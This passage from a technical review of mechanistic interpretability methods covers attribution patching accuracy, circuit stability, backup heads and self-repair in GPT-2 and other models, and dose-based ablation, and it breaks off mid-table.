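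In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores had correlations above 0.8 with exact patching on all six of their tasks, always higher than EAP's. But EAP ranked the full set of connections more accurately, and EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching only among roughly the top 50. Averaging just the clean and counterfactual gradients produced circuits about as good as EAP-IG's on five of the six tasks.

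Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest exact effects, then divided by the range of all exact effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching's error ranged from 7% to 69%, and for IOI in GPT-2 it was 18%. They attribute most of the error to the curvature of the network after the component. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the leading error term is ½ δᵀHδ, which they can compute with one more backward pass.

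Adding this term reduced the IOI error in GPT-2 from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five small steps reduced the error to 3%. A single step can also overshoot, and in Pythia-410M it raised the IOI error from 22% to 47%. The term does little for a saturated component, because the curvature is nearly zero as well. In the sigmoid example, it raises the estimate from 0.0005 to only 0.0027. The ratio of the correction to the estimate is still a useful warning. It is about 5 in this example, and Zhang and Wang flag components above 0.3. That threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

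The factual-recall results are harder to interpret. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had an error of 69%. Integrating along each head's own path should approach the exact effect, but it still had an error of 64%, as did the five-step correction. Something other than curvature probably caused much of that error, perhaps a mismatch between the estimated and the measured intervention.

A ranking that is good overall can still misplace important components. In Zhang and Wang's experiment, head 4.11, part of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, had the 7th largest exact effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

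Averaging over more prompts does not reliably remove such errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's error tends to have the same sign from prompt to prompt. In a small GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Because the errors recur, corrections learned from exact patching on some prompts can be applied to others. On a factual task, this cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79%.

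Attribution patching's accuracy on one model is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the results of exact patching. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a type of perturbation whose exact effect was negative.

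### Variation between prompts and between methods

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separated real variation from estimation noise by computing exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an exact score across prompts was often about half its mean, while that of an EAP score often exceeded its mean.

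The averages can still be useful despite this. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. But circuit discovery also applies a cut-off, and small errors determine which connections near the cut-off enter the circuit. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and reran EAP-IG, pairs of circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of connections they shared divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, before calling a circuit stable.

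Changing the estimator had even larger effects. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averaging only the two endpoint gradients gave a circuit that overlapped by 0.07 with the median circuit from seven variants. However, these were poor circuits, which had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

Li and Subramani found a similar problem at larger scale. Across six tasks and five models, the EAP-IG and RelP scores of heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Changing the method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (about 37% of their components, for circuits of equal size), while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 (about 72%).

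Part of the disagreement may come from the methods' different targets, since RelP takes its coefficients from a single run, while EAP-IG averages gradients between the two prompts.

The high overlap between tasks has a simpler explanation in the Gemma-2 models, where MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma-2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. If a method selects the top 10% of these, or about 23 components, and nearly all are MLP blocks, the circuits of any two tasks must be similar because they draw on the same 26 blocks.

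### From a score to a test

Gradient scores can be used to shortlist components for testing. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by the absolute value of their estimates and patching them exactly from the top down. Testing a component whose score is too high wastes one run, but a component whose score is too low may never be tested, so a low score is not evidence that a component is unnecessary.

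One way to check for effects the shortlist missed is to patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that do not. If effects roughly add up, this gives an upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect. Redundant components violate that condition, and backup heads in particular can score low.

Sometimes the shortlist is too poor to use. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in balancing parentheses, reports that gradient approximations did not yield circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour reasonably well, and the researchers returned to exact patching.

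## Backup components and joint removal

Removing components one at a time understates their importance when one can replace another's function, as with the lamp's two parallel switches. Researchers first noticed this in transformers when a large knockout did surprisingly little damage.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI fell by only 5%. They then measured how strongly each remaining head directly affected the output, and called the eight strongest backup name movers. They suspected that dropout during training caused this backup behavior.

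McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when later layers can respond to the removal.

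McGrath et al. expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because a removal can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the removal, which they called the Hydra effect. In the middle layers, changes further downstream restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout may still contribute to self-repair in GPT-2.

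Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in the later layers of models from several families, but the amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

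They speculate that an early component writes a signal that some task is still open, and that the first head able to do the task does it and cancels the signal. If that head is missing, the signal persists and a later head responds to it. Two observations support this: the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text, and they start copying names on IOI when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that induction heads do not seem to have backups.

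### Repair without a backup

A removal can do little damage even when no other component takes over. One cause is normalisation, which enlarges what remains when a removal shortens the stream. If it divides the stream by S before the removal of a head in the last layer and by S′ afterwards, and nothing else responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

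S/S′ is usually greater than 1. If the original logit is 15, the ratio is 1.02, and the removed direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the loss. On the tokens where a head had its largest direct effects, normalisation offset about 30% of the effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda regard this figure as rough.

Another cause is what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This small loss accurately reflects the head's net contribution because the model has no backup head and was gaining only 0.3x from this one. In the final MLP blocks they examined, a few neurons often did much of the repair, but the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M,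 no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

The IOI circuit seems to combine backups with anti-erasure. When Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads' contribution rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.17, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation.

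The negative name movers probably supplied much of the rest, because they push down names that earlier heads have promoted. In patching experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, removing head 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.27 when the name movers had also been removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this opposition exists before anything is removed.

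### Removing components together

Joint removal tests for redundancy directly. Let D(A) be the damage from removing A, and D(A, B) the damage from removing both A and B. The pairwise interaction is

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The behaviour needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
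| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If either component suffices, neither is necessary on its own, but the model needs at least one of them. The interaction also equals [D(A, B) − D(A)] − D(B), the increase in B's effect once A is removed. It has the opposite sign to the interaction in a single component's noising score, which was −1 for an OR gate. That interaction measures how a component's effect changes when the rest of the model becomes clean, while this one measures how it changes when another component is removed.

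Gong and colleagues compared separate and joint removals on IOI, where the intact logit difference was 2.57:

| Heads zeroed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when zeroed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 when they are gone. With all 11 heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model's accuracy is still 71%.

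Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a smaller interaction between MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should be completed with a later year. Removing block 1 caused damage of 0.374 and removing block 2 caused 0.517. Removing both caused 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that one component is a backup for the other. In the anti-erasure example, removing the head causes a loss of 0.3x, removing the neuron causes a gain of 0.7x, and removing both causes a loss of 0.3x. The interaction is 0.3x − 0.3x + 0.7x = 0.7x, even though the neuron never replaces the head's contribution.

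Pairwise tests can also miss redundancy. If any one of three components suffices for a behaviour, removing two leaves the third, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Only removing all three shows that the behaviour depends on them.

The measure of behaviour matters too. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models that handle images and text on questions where the picture conflicts with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads that promote the knowledge-based answer changed many predictions, and in 85.5% of those cases removing any single head would not have changed the prediction. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%.

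These figures need not reflect compensation, because removing single heads still reduced the answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7. Suppose an answer has a margin of 3 and each of 21 heads contributes 0.2 to it. Removing all 21 heads would change the answer and removing any one would not, even though their effects on the margin add up with no interaction.

### Finding backups by conditional removal

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find the backups of a known set of components. They remove each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the known set, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. If S is the known set, u is a candidate, and z is the list of logits after the removals in its subscript (z_0 with none), the score is

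score(u) = size(z_S − z_{S,u}) − size(z_0 − z_u)

For a list of logit changes v, the size is the average over prompts of

Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i v_i

and p_i is the probability that the intact model gives to token i. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts for nothing, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The score needs no information about which answer is right.

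They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their example is a model whose logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

Here w is a set of logit changes that the behaviour needs, q is 1 when the main components are present and 0 after their removal, and b is the backup's activation. An irrelevant component n has the same activation as b, say 1, but does not appear in the formula. When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so zeroing b has no effect and the gradient for b is zero. The same holds for n. When q = 0, the bracket equals b, so zeroing b removes w, but zeroing n still has no effect.

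Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model must therefore rank b and n equally. The proof does not rule out using other kinds of evidence from the intact model. For instance, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name identified the IOI backups very well, but this requires knowing what to look for.

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Pairing each of the 8 backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs, so an AUC of 0.941 means that the backup ranks higher in about 1,001 of them.

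| What the score measures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* with GradDrop, the best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing states. Taking the same difference between two AtP* scores gave an AUC of 0.938. The result also held under four replacement values, with AUCs from 0.941 for zero to 0.974 for the mean. Freezing normalisation raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling the stream does not explain the result.

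A high AUC can still leave many false alarms when the targets are few, and only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups. The test also favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had identified those backups by knocking out the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set without removing any heads. It consists of five heads that resemble name movers but contribute little in the intact model. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single removal scored 0.444.

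The results depend heavily on which heads are in the known set. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the backups grow in response to losing the name movers in particular. Using only one name mover as the known set gave an AUC of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the full set of name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

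They next tested whether the selected heads fill a gap in the circuit. A circuit without backups should suffer more than the full model when the name movers disappear. Incompleteness is the size of that mismatch:

incompleteness = |loss in the full model − loss in the circuit|

Both losses come from removing the name movers, with every head outside the circuit fixed at its mean. Adding the eight top-ranked heads cut incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. But when heads were ranked only by their effect after the name movers were removed, adding the top ones cut incompleteness to 0.18, even though that ranking had a much lower AUC. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

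The conditional score's advantage over intact-model scores is less clear outside IOI. Across 12 tests of other head groups and prompt forms, all in GPT-2 small, its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.123. In eight other models, removing the heads it selected along with the main induction heads did on average 6.7 times as much damage as removing random heads along with the main induction heads. When AtP* selected the heads, the average was 6.9 times.

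### When removing more does less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small hurt performance on IOI less than removing only the 26 heads in the circuit. They removed each head by replacing its activations with those from a prompt in which every name was different.

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
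| All 144 | 3.68 |

The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. Replacing the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, because the heads' original activations then push the model towards the wrong name. This pattern held on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs.

When all 144 heads take their values from a prompt with different names, no head can carry information about "Mary" or "John" to the end of the sentence, so the logit difference should be close to zero. The larger loss from removing only the circuit therefore means that the model then prefers the wrong name. This may be because "John" appears twice, so any remaining head that copies names without distinguishing between them will tend to favour it. The loss of 4.75 does not make the circuit more necessary than the full set of heads that contains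 it.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Zeroing two first-layer heads separately caused losses that added up to 2.244, but zeroing both together caused a loss of only 0.732. Zeroing at least one of the heads alone must have caused a loss of 1.122 or more, so zeroing the other as well reversed some of the damage.

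The paper calls this negative interaction "redundancy", and *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the word the same way for attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models. This usage covers components whose effects overlap, but not backups, which hide the loss from a single removal and produce a positive interaction. A chain, in which one component relies on another's output, also gives a negative interaction. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads rely on the output of the heads that detect repetition, so all 36 pairs of one head from each group have negative interactions.

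### Backup heads that barely respond

The same patching experiments cast doubt on some of the IOI backups. The table shows how much the logit difference falls when each backup is patched with its counterfactual activation, before and after the three name movers are patched the same way.

| Head | Loss with name movers | Loss without them | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
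| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 barely interact with the name movers, although Wang and colleagues had described all three as closely resembling them. Head 11.2 responds most strongly. It harms performance in the intact model and attends more to the first "John".

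The type of removal could explain some of this. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, Gong and colleagues mostly used zero ablation, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from a matched prompt. But matched prompts do not generally suppress the backup response. Without head 11.2, the average interaction in the table is 0.066, close to the average growth of 0.057 that Gong and colleagues measured for all eight backups under gradual zeroing. For the MLP blocks in the task about years, mean ablation and matched prompts also gave interactions of the same sign and similar size. Neither comparison covers the three heads individually, so the replacement value may still be part of the explanation.

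The way Wang and colleagues chose the backups seems a better explanation. They selected heads with a large direct effect after the knockout, without requiring that effect to have grown. Head 9.0 reads the stream before the name movers write to it, since 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer and 10.0 is in a later one. Knocking them out therefore cannot change head 9.0's output, only how later layers use it.

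Heads 10.10 and 10.1 receive the output of 9.6 and 9.9, so they could respond to changes in it. Their direct effects may have grown while later heads or normalisation cancelled the increase, which would leave the total effects in the table unchanged. Measuring the direct and total effects under all three replacement values would show whether this happened.

The different measures also help explain why conditional co-ablation ranks the known backups highly. It counts changes across the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup's effect by that measure was on the difference between the two names. A head's overall effect can therefore grow a lot while its effect on the logit difference stays the same. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 may be backups in that broader sense, but the name movers do not hide their importance for choosing between "Mary" and "John".

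### The cost of searching combinations

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 joint removals, and testing every triple takes 487,344. The heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets in total, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone form about 67 million.

Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this computation by fixing one set of components in advance. With the name movers as that set, it needs 283 runs over the prompts besides the intact run, compared with 567 for measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately. It also captures interactions that involve several name movers at once, which pairwise tests miss. Gong and colleagues scanned the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one graphics processor, using 48 prompts.

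The method still needs a starting set, and removing components one at a time may not identify one, because two components that fully compensate for each other both score zero. Denoising is a better starting point when a suitable counterfactual prompt exists. On IOI, it ranks the three name movers highest.

Removing heads grouped by function can also miss important combinations. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of circuit heads, and then whole functional groups, the circuit and the full model responded similarly. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to maximise the mismatch, found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

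## Placing removals on one scale of signal strength

Halving an activation may remove much more or much less than half of the information it carries. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore measure an intervention by its effect on the signal that separates two classes of prompt, such as true and false statements.

### From an activation to a dose

Take a matched pair of prompts, x and x′, that call for opposite answers, and let a(x) and a(x′) be one component's activations on them. Their midpoint and difference are

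m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2  and  D = a(x′) − a(x)

If a researcher forces the activation on x to the value v, the dose is

dose = 2(m − v) / D

The dose is +1 when v is the clean value a(x) and −1 when v is a(x′), the value that noising inserts. At 0, the activation is halfway between the two and favours neither class.

Suppose a(x) = 3 and a(x′) = 1. Then m = 2, D = −2, and the dose is v − 2. Halving the activation to 1.5 gives a dose of −0.5, which is already on the wrong class's side of the midpoint. Zeroing it gives −2, twice as far past the midpoint as the opposite prompt's own activation. Multiplying the activation by 2/3 removes the class signal exactly.

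On other pairs, the same two operations give very different doses:

| a(x) | a(x′) | Dose after halving | Dose after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −5 | −11 |

The top two rows show the same pair of prompts, with one row for each prompt. Zeroing an activation of 1 moves it further from the opposite class, which strengthens the signal for the right answer. Replacing the activation with any constant gives opposite doses on the two prompts. The activation then no longer distinguishes the prompts, but unless the constant is the midpoint of the two original activations, it also pushes the model towards the same answer on both. Li and Janson call the loss of the distinction "deletion" and the push "spoofing".

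Soft ablation avoids this problem if the replacement value is a(x′). Keeping a fraction s gives a dose of 2s − 1 on every pair, so s = 0.5 removes exactly the class signal.

### Where zero, mean and resample ablation land

| Method | Dose on a given pair | Average dose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 2m/D | 0 only if the midpoints are zero |
| Mean ablation, with mean ā | 2(m − ā)/D | 0 if the reference set has equal numbers of both classes |
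| Resampling from the same task | near +1 or near −1 | about 0 if the classes are balanced |

Mean ablation is neutral on average but can be far from neutral on a particular pair. The formula divides by D, so the dose is very large when a pair's activations barely differ. In Ahmad and colleagues' true/false experiments, mean ablation doses reached 5.1 in absolute value.

Resampling has a more erratic effect, because a donor prompt of the same class leaves the signal almost intact and a donor of the opposite class reverses it. An average over many donors therefore mixes runs that barely change the signal with runs that reverse it, and few of the runs remove it.

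On the IOI task, mean ablation had a median dose of 0.03 for name mover 9.6 and 0.00 for name mover 9.9. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of pairs with 9.6 and 8% with 9.9, so mean ablation is not the same test for the two heads, even though both medians are close to zero. A single dose also describes only a position along the line between a head's outputs for the two prompts, and the head's mean output is a vector that need not lie on that line.

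### Measuring a later component at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues wanted to know how later components respond as the signal in an important early component, which they call the core, weakens. They measure the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens. For each dose λ, they take three steps:

1. Run x with the core forced to dose λ, and record the margin.
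2. Run x′ with its own core also forced to dose λ, and store the later component's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with the later component set to the stored value.

The later component's contribution, E(λ), is how much the margin falls from the first run to the third. At that dose, the component supports the right answer if E(λ) is positive and opposes it if E(λ) is negative.

Applying the dose to both prompts keeps the comparison symmetrical. In the example with activations of 3 and 1, a dose of 0.5 sets the core to 2.5 on x and 1.5 on x′. At a dose of 0, the core has the same value on both prompts, so any remaining contribution must come from class information that reaches the later component by other routes.

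A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose the later component's activation is c(x) + g·a(x), where c(x) stands for everything it receives from elsewhere, and each unit of this activation adds w to the margin. At dose λ the core's values on the two prompts differ by −λD, so the swap in the third step lowers the margin by

E(λ) = own + γλ, with own = w[c(x) − c(x′)] and γ = −wgD

The contribution then changes linearly with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope γ a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the signal on. A component that stays inactive until the signal falls below some threshold would have a contribution that stays flat and then rises.

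### The linear law in four models

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether a statement was true or false, and the researchers read its answer at a single token. They took true statements from a collection of about 1,200 facts and made false ones by replacing the answer with another of the same type. They kept only the true-false pairs that the model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

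They chose components by inspecting the weights to see which words each neuron's output promotes or suppresses. They kept neurons and similar directions that affect words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". One or two neurons in each model reliably supported the right answer on both classes, and these became the core.

Reversing the core (a dose of −1) lowered the margin by 52.7–56.6%, which the researchers describe as the core's share of the behaviour. But reversal adds false information as well as removing true information. If the margin falls linearly with the dose, removing the signal alone would lower it by only about half as much.

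Of the 81 directions that could receive the core's output, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

The table shows the contribution, in logits, of one strong counterweight from each model, averaged over true and false statements. The values at dose 0 come from the fitted lines, and the others are measured.

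| Model | Slope | Intact (+1) | Signal removed (0) | Signal reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.73 | −1.07 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Qwen | −1.16 | −2.87 | −1.79 | −0.51 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −0.76 | −0.39 | 0.04 |

All four neurons push the intact model away from the right answer. They still do so, less strongly, when the core's signal is gone, so none of them takes over the core's role at that point. When the signal is reversed, the core pushes towards the wrong answer and three of the neurons push towards the right one, as expected of components that counteract the core.

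The researchers tested the straight line by fitting it at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then measuring contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The line explained 91% of the variance at the new doses in Llama (R² = 0.91), 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral.

These results are stronger evidence that the response is smooth than that it is linear. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, and joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the squared error of a single straight line, while a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The curvature is small, though, and allowing for it changed the slopes by only 0.6% to 2.5%.

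The law also needed separate "own" terms for true and false statements, although the two would be equal in the simple linear model above. Forcing them to be equal made the predictions for Mistral less accurate than a constant prediction (R² of −0.41), so the later layers must respond differently to the two classes even where each line is nearly straight.

Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off, so the line overpredicts them. Only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines past that point. The law therefore can't predict the effect of zero or mean ablation on the many pairs where it amounts to a dose outside −1 to +1.

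### How far the weights predict the slopes

If a counterweight's slope is a property of the trained network, the weights should show some trace of it. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector that the core writes to the stream aligns with the vectors through which each later direction reads from the stream, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

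The alignment doesn't show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it leaves out any influence that passes through attention patterns. It also correlates about as well with a direction's contribution in the intact model (0.68 to 0.86), which is hard to avoid because that contribution equals own + γ. Fitting the slopes without the intact run still gave correlations of 0.43 to 0.83. The weights therefore help predict which directions interact strongly with the core, but finding out how they interact still requires an intervention.

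### The name movers' counterweights

The IOI circuit is a useful check because other researchers chose its heads. Ahmad and colleagues dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together in GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11, seven followed the linear law, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

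The smaller slopes broadly match the patching results for backup heads. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 had the largest slopes of the backups Wang and colleagues identified, and they had also changed most when the name movers were patched. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly responded in either experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually towards their counterfactual values, and each head's interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly linearly.

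Negative name mover 11.10 had a curved response. It receives much of the name movers' signal through head 10.7, which changes at the same time. When the researchers dosed 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. A component's slope therefore depends on which other components are free to respond.

Some of these results depend on including the intact run. Without it, two of the seven heads lost significance, and a head in layer 8 became significant even though it cannot receive the name movers' output.

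### Release or backup

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". Ahmad and colleagues propose one that generalises anti-erasure. In their account, removing the core's signal also removes the counterweights' opposition to it, so an experimenter who sees only the intact and ablated runs concludes that another component has compensated for the loss.

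The four neurons in the table fit this account well because they oppose the right answer before any intervention. The models also respond the same way before instruction tuning. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons the researchers checked. Rushing and Nanda's rough figure for ablated heads is 30%, but the two figures aren't comparable because deleting a signal usually shrinks the residual stream, while reversing it need not.

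The account is less convincing for components that do not oppose the right answer in the intact model. Mistral's neuron 4907 in layer 24 has an own term of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is almost zero in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues class it as a counterweight whose opposition to the core cancels the information it receives from elsewhere. But it also behaves like the dormant backup that Gong and colleagues describe, since it contributes almost nothing until the main component fails.

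A straight line doesn't show which description is right. In Gong and colleagues' formula, a fully active backup contributes (1 − q)w. If q fell gradually from 1 to 0 as the main components weakened, that contribution would also follow a straight line with a negative slope. The straight lines are evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly, as is the steady growth of the IOI backups when Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers.

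Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (November 2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair on IOI comes from weaker suppression. They removed heads that retrieve the right name, then separated the response of copy-suppression heads, which push that name's score down, from that of other components. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, other components 0.51, and normalisation the rest.

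The balance varied widely between models in the Pythia family, even when the heads removed had contributed similar amounts:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.851 |
| Repair from weaker suppression | 0.583 | −0.045 | 0.076 |
| Repair from other heads | 0.171 | 1.106 | 0.071 |
| Repair from MLP blocks | −0.010 | −0.085 | 0.073 |
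| Repair from normalisation | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Remaining loss in logit difference | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.581 |

Weaker suppression explains most of the repair in the smallest model but none of it in Pythia-1B, so the best-known suppressors are not enough to explain self-repair, even on this one task. The general claim could still be true, because Gupta and colleagues counted only two copy-suppression heads in each Pythia model, and some of the other heads could be counterweights.

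Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Copy-suppression heads still suppressed the right name less, as expected if they respond directly to the retrieved signal. The backup heads' contributions had risen after full removal, but here they stayed near zero or fell slightly. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to some wider change in the computation, which measuring the alignment between their weights and the core's would not detect.

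The evidence for counterweights is strongest on short factual statements, for components with readable links to truth and falsity. The researchers selected components for those links, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays does not measure how common counterweights are in general. They also studied only one answer position, so the law may not hold when a model writes a longer text.

Ahmad and colleagues say that a component would count against their account if it had almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. Their experiments don't rule out such components elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues' backup heads would be good candidates for testing this. If the heads' contributions changed steadily from the first small reduction in the retrieval signal, the coupling would already exist in the intact model, whereas if they stayed flat until most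 of the signal was gone, the ablation would have activated them.

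## Theorems on when patching and removal agree

Patching and removal can disagree even when no component responds to the loss of another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a simplified network in which every component adds its own contribution to one number, the readout, whose sign determines the answer. The logit difference on IOI would be such a readout if normalisation had no effect and changes in earlier components did not affect later ones.

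### Contrast and level

Take two prompts, A and B, for which the readout should be positive on A and negative on B. Let c(A) and c(B) be one component's contributions. Copying its activation from A into the run on B changes the readout by the component's contrast:

c(A) − c(B)

Setting the component to zero on B changes the readout by −c(B), which depends only on its level on B. That level and the contrast between A and B can vary independently. A component that contributes 5 on both prompts has a contrast of 0 and a level of 5, while one that contributes 5 on A and nothing on B has a contrast of 5 and a level of 0 on B.

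The difference can make two ordinary components look redundant:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 1.8 | −0.2 |
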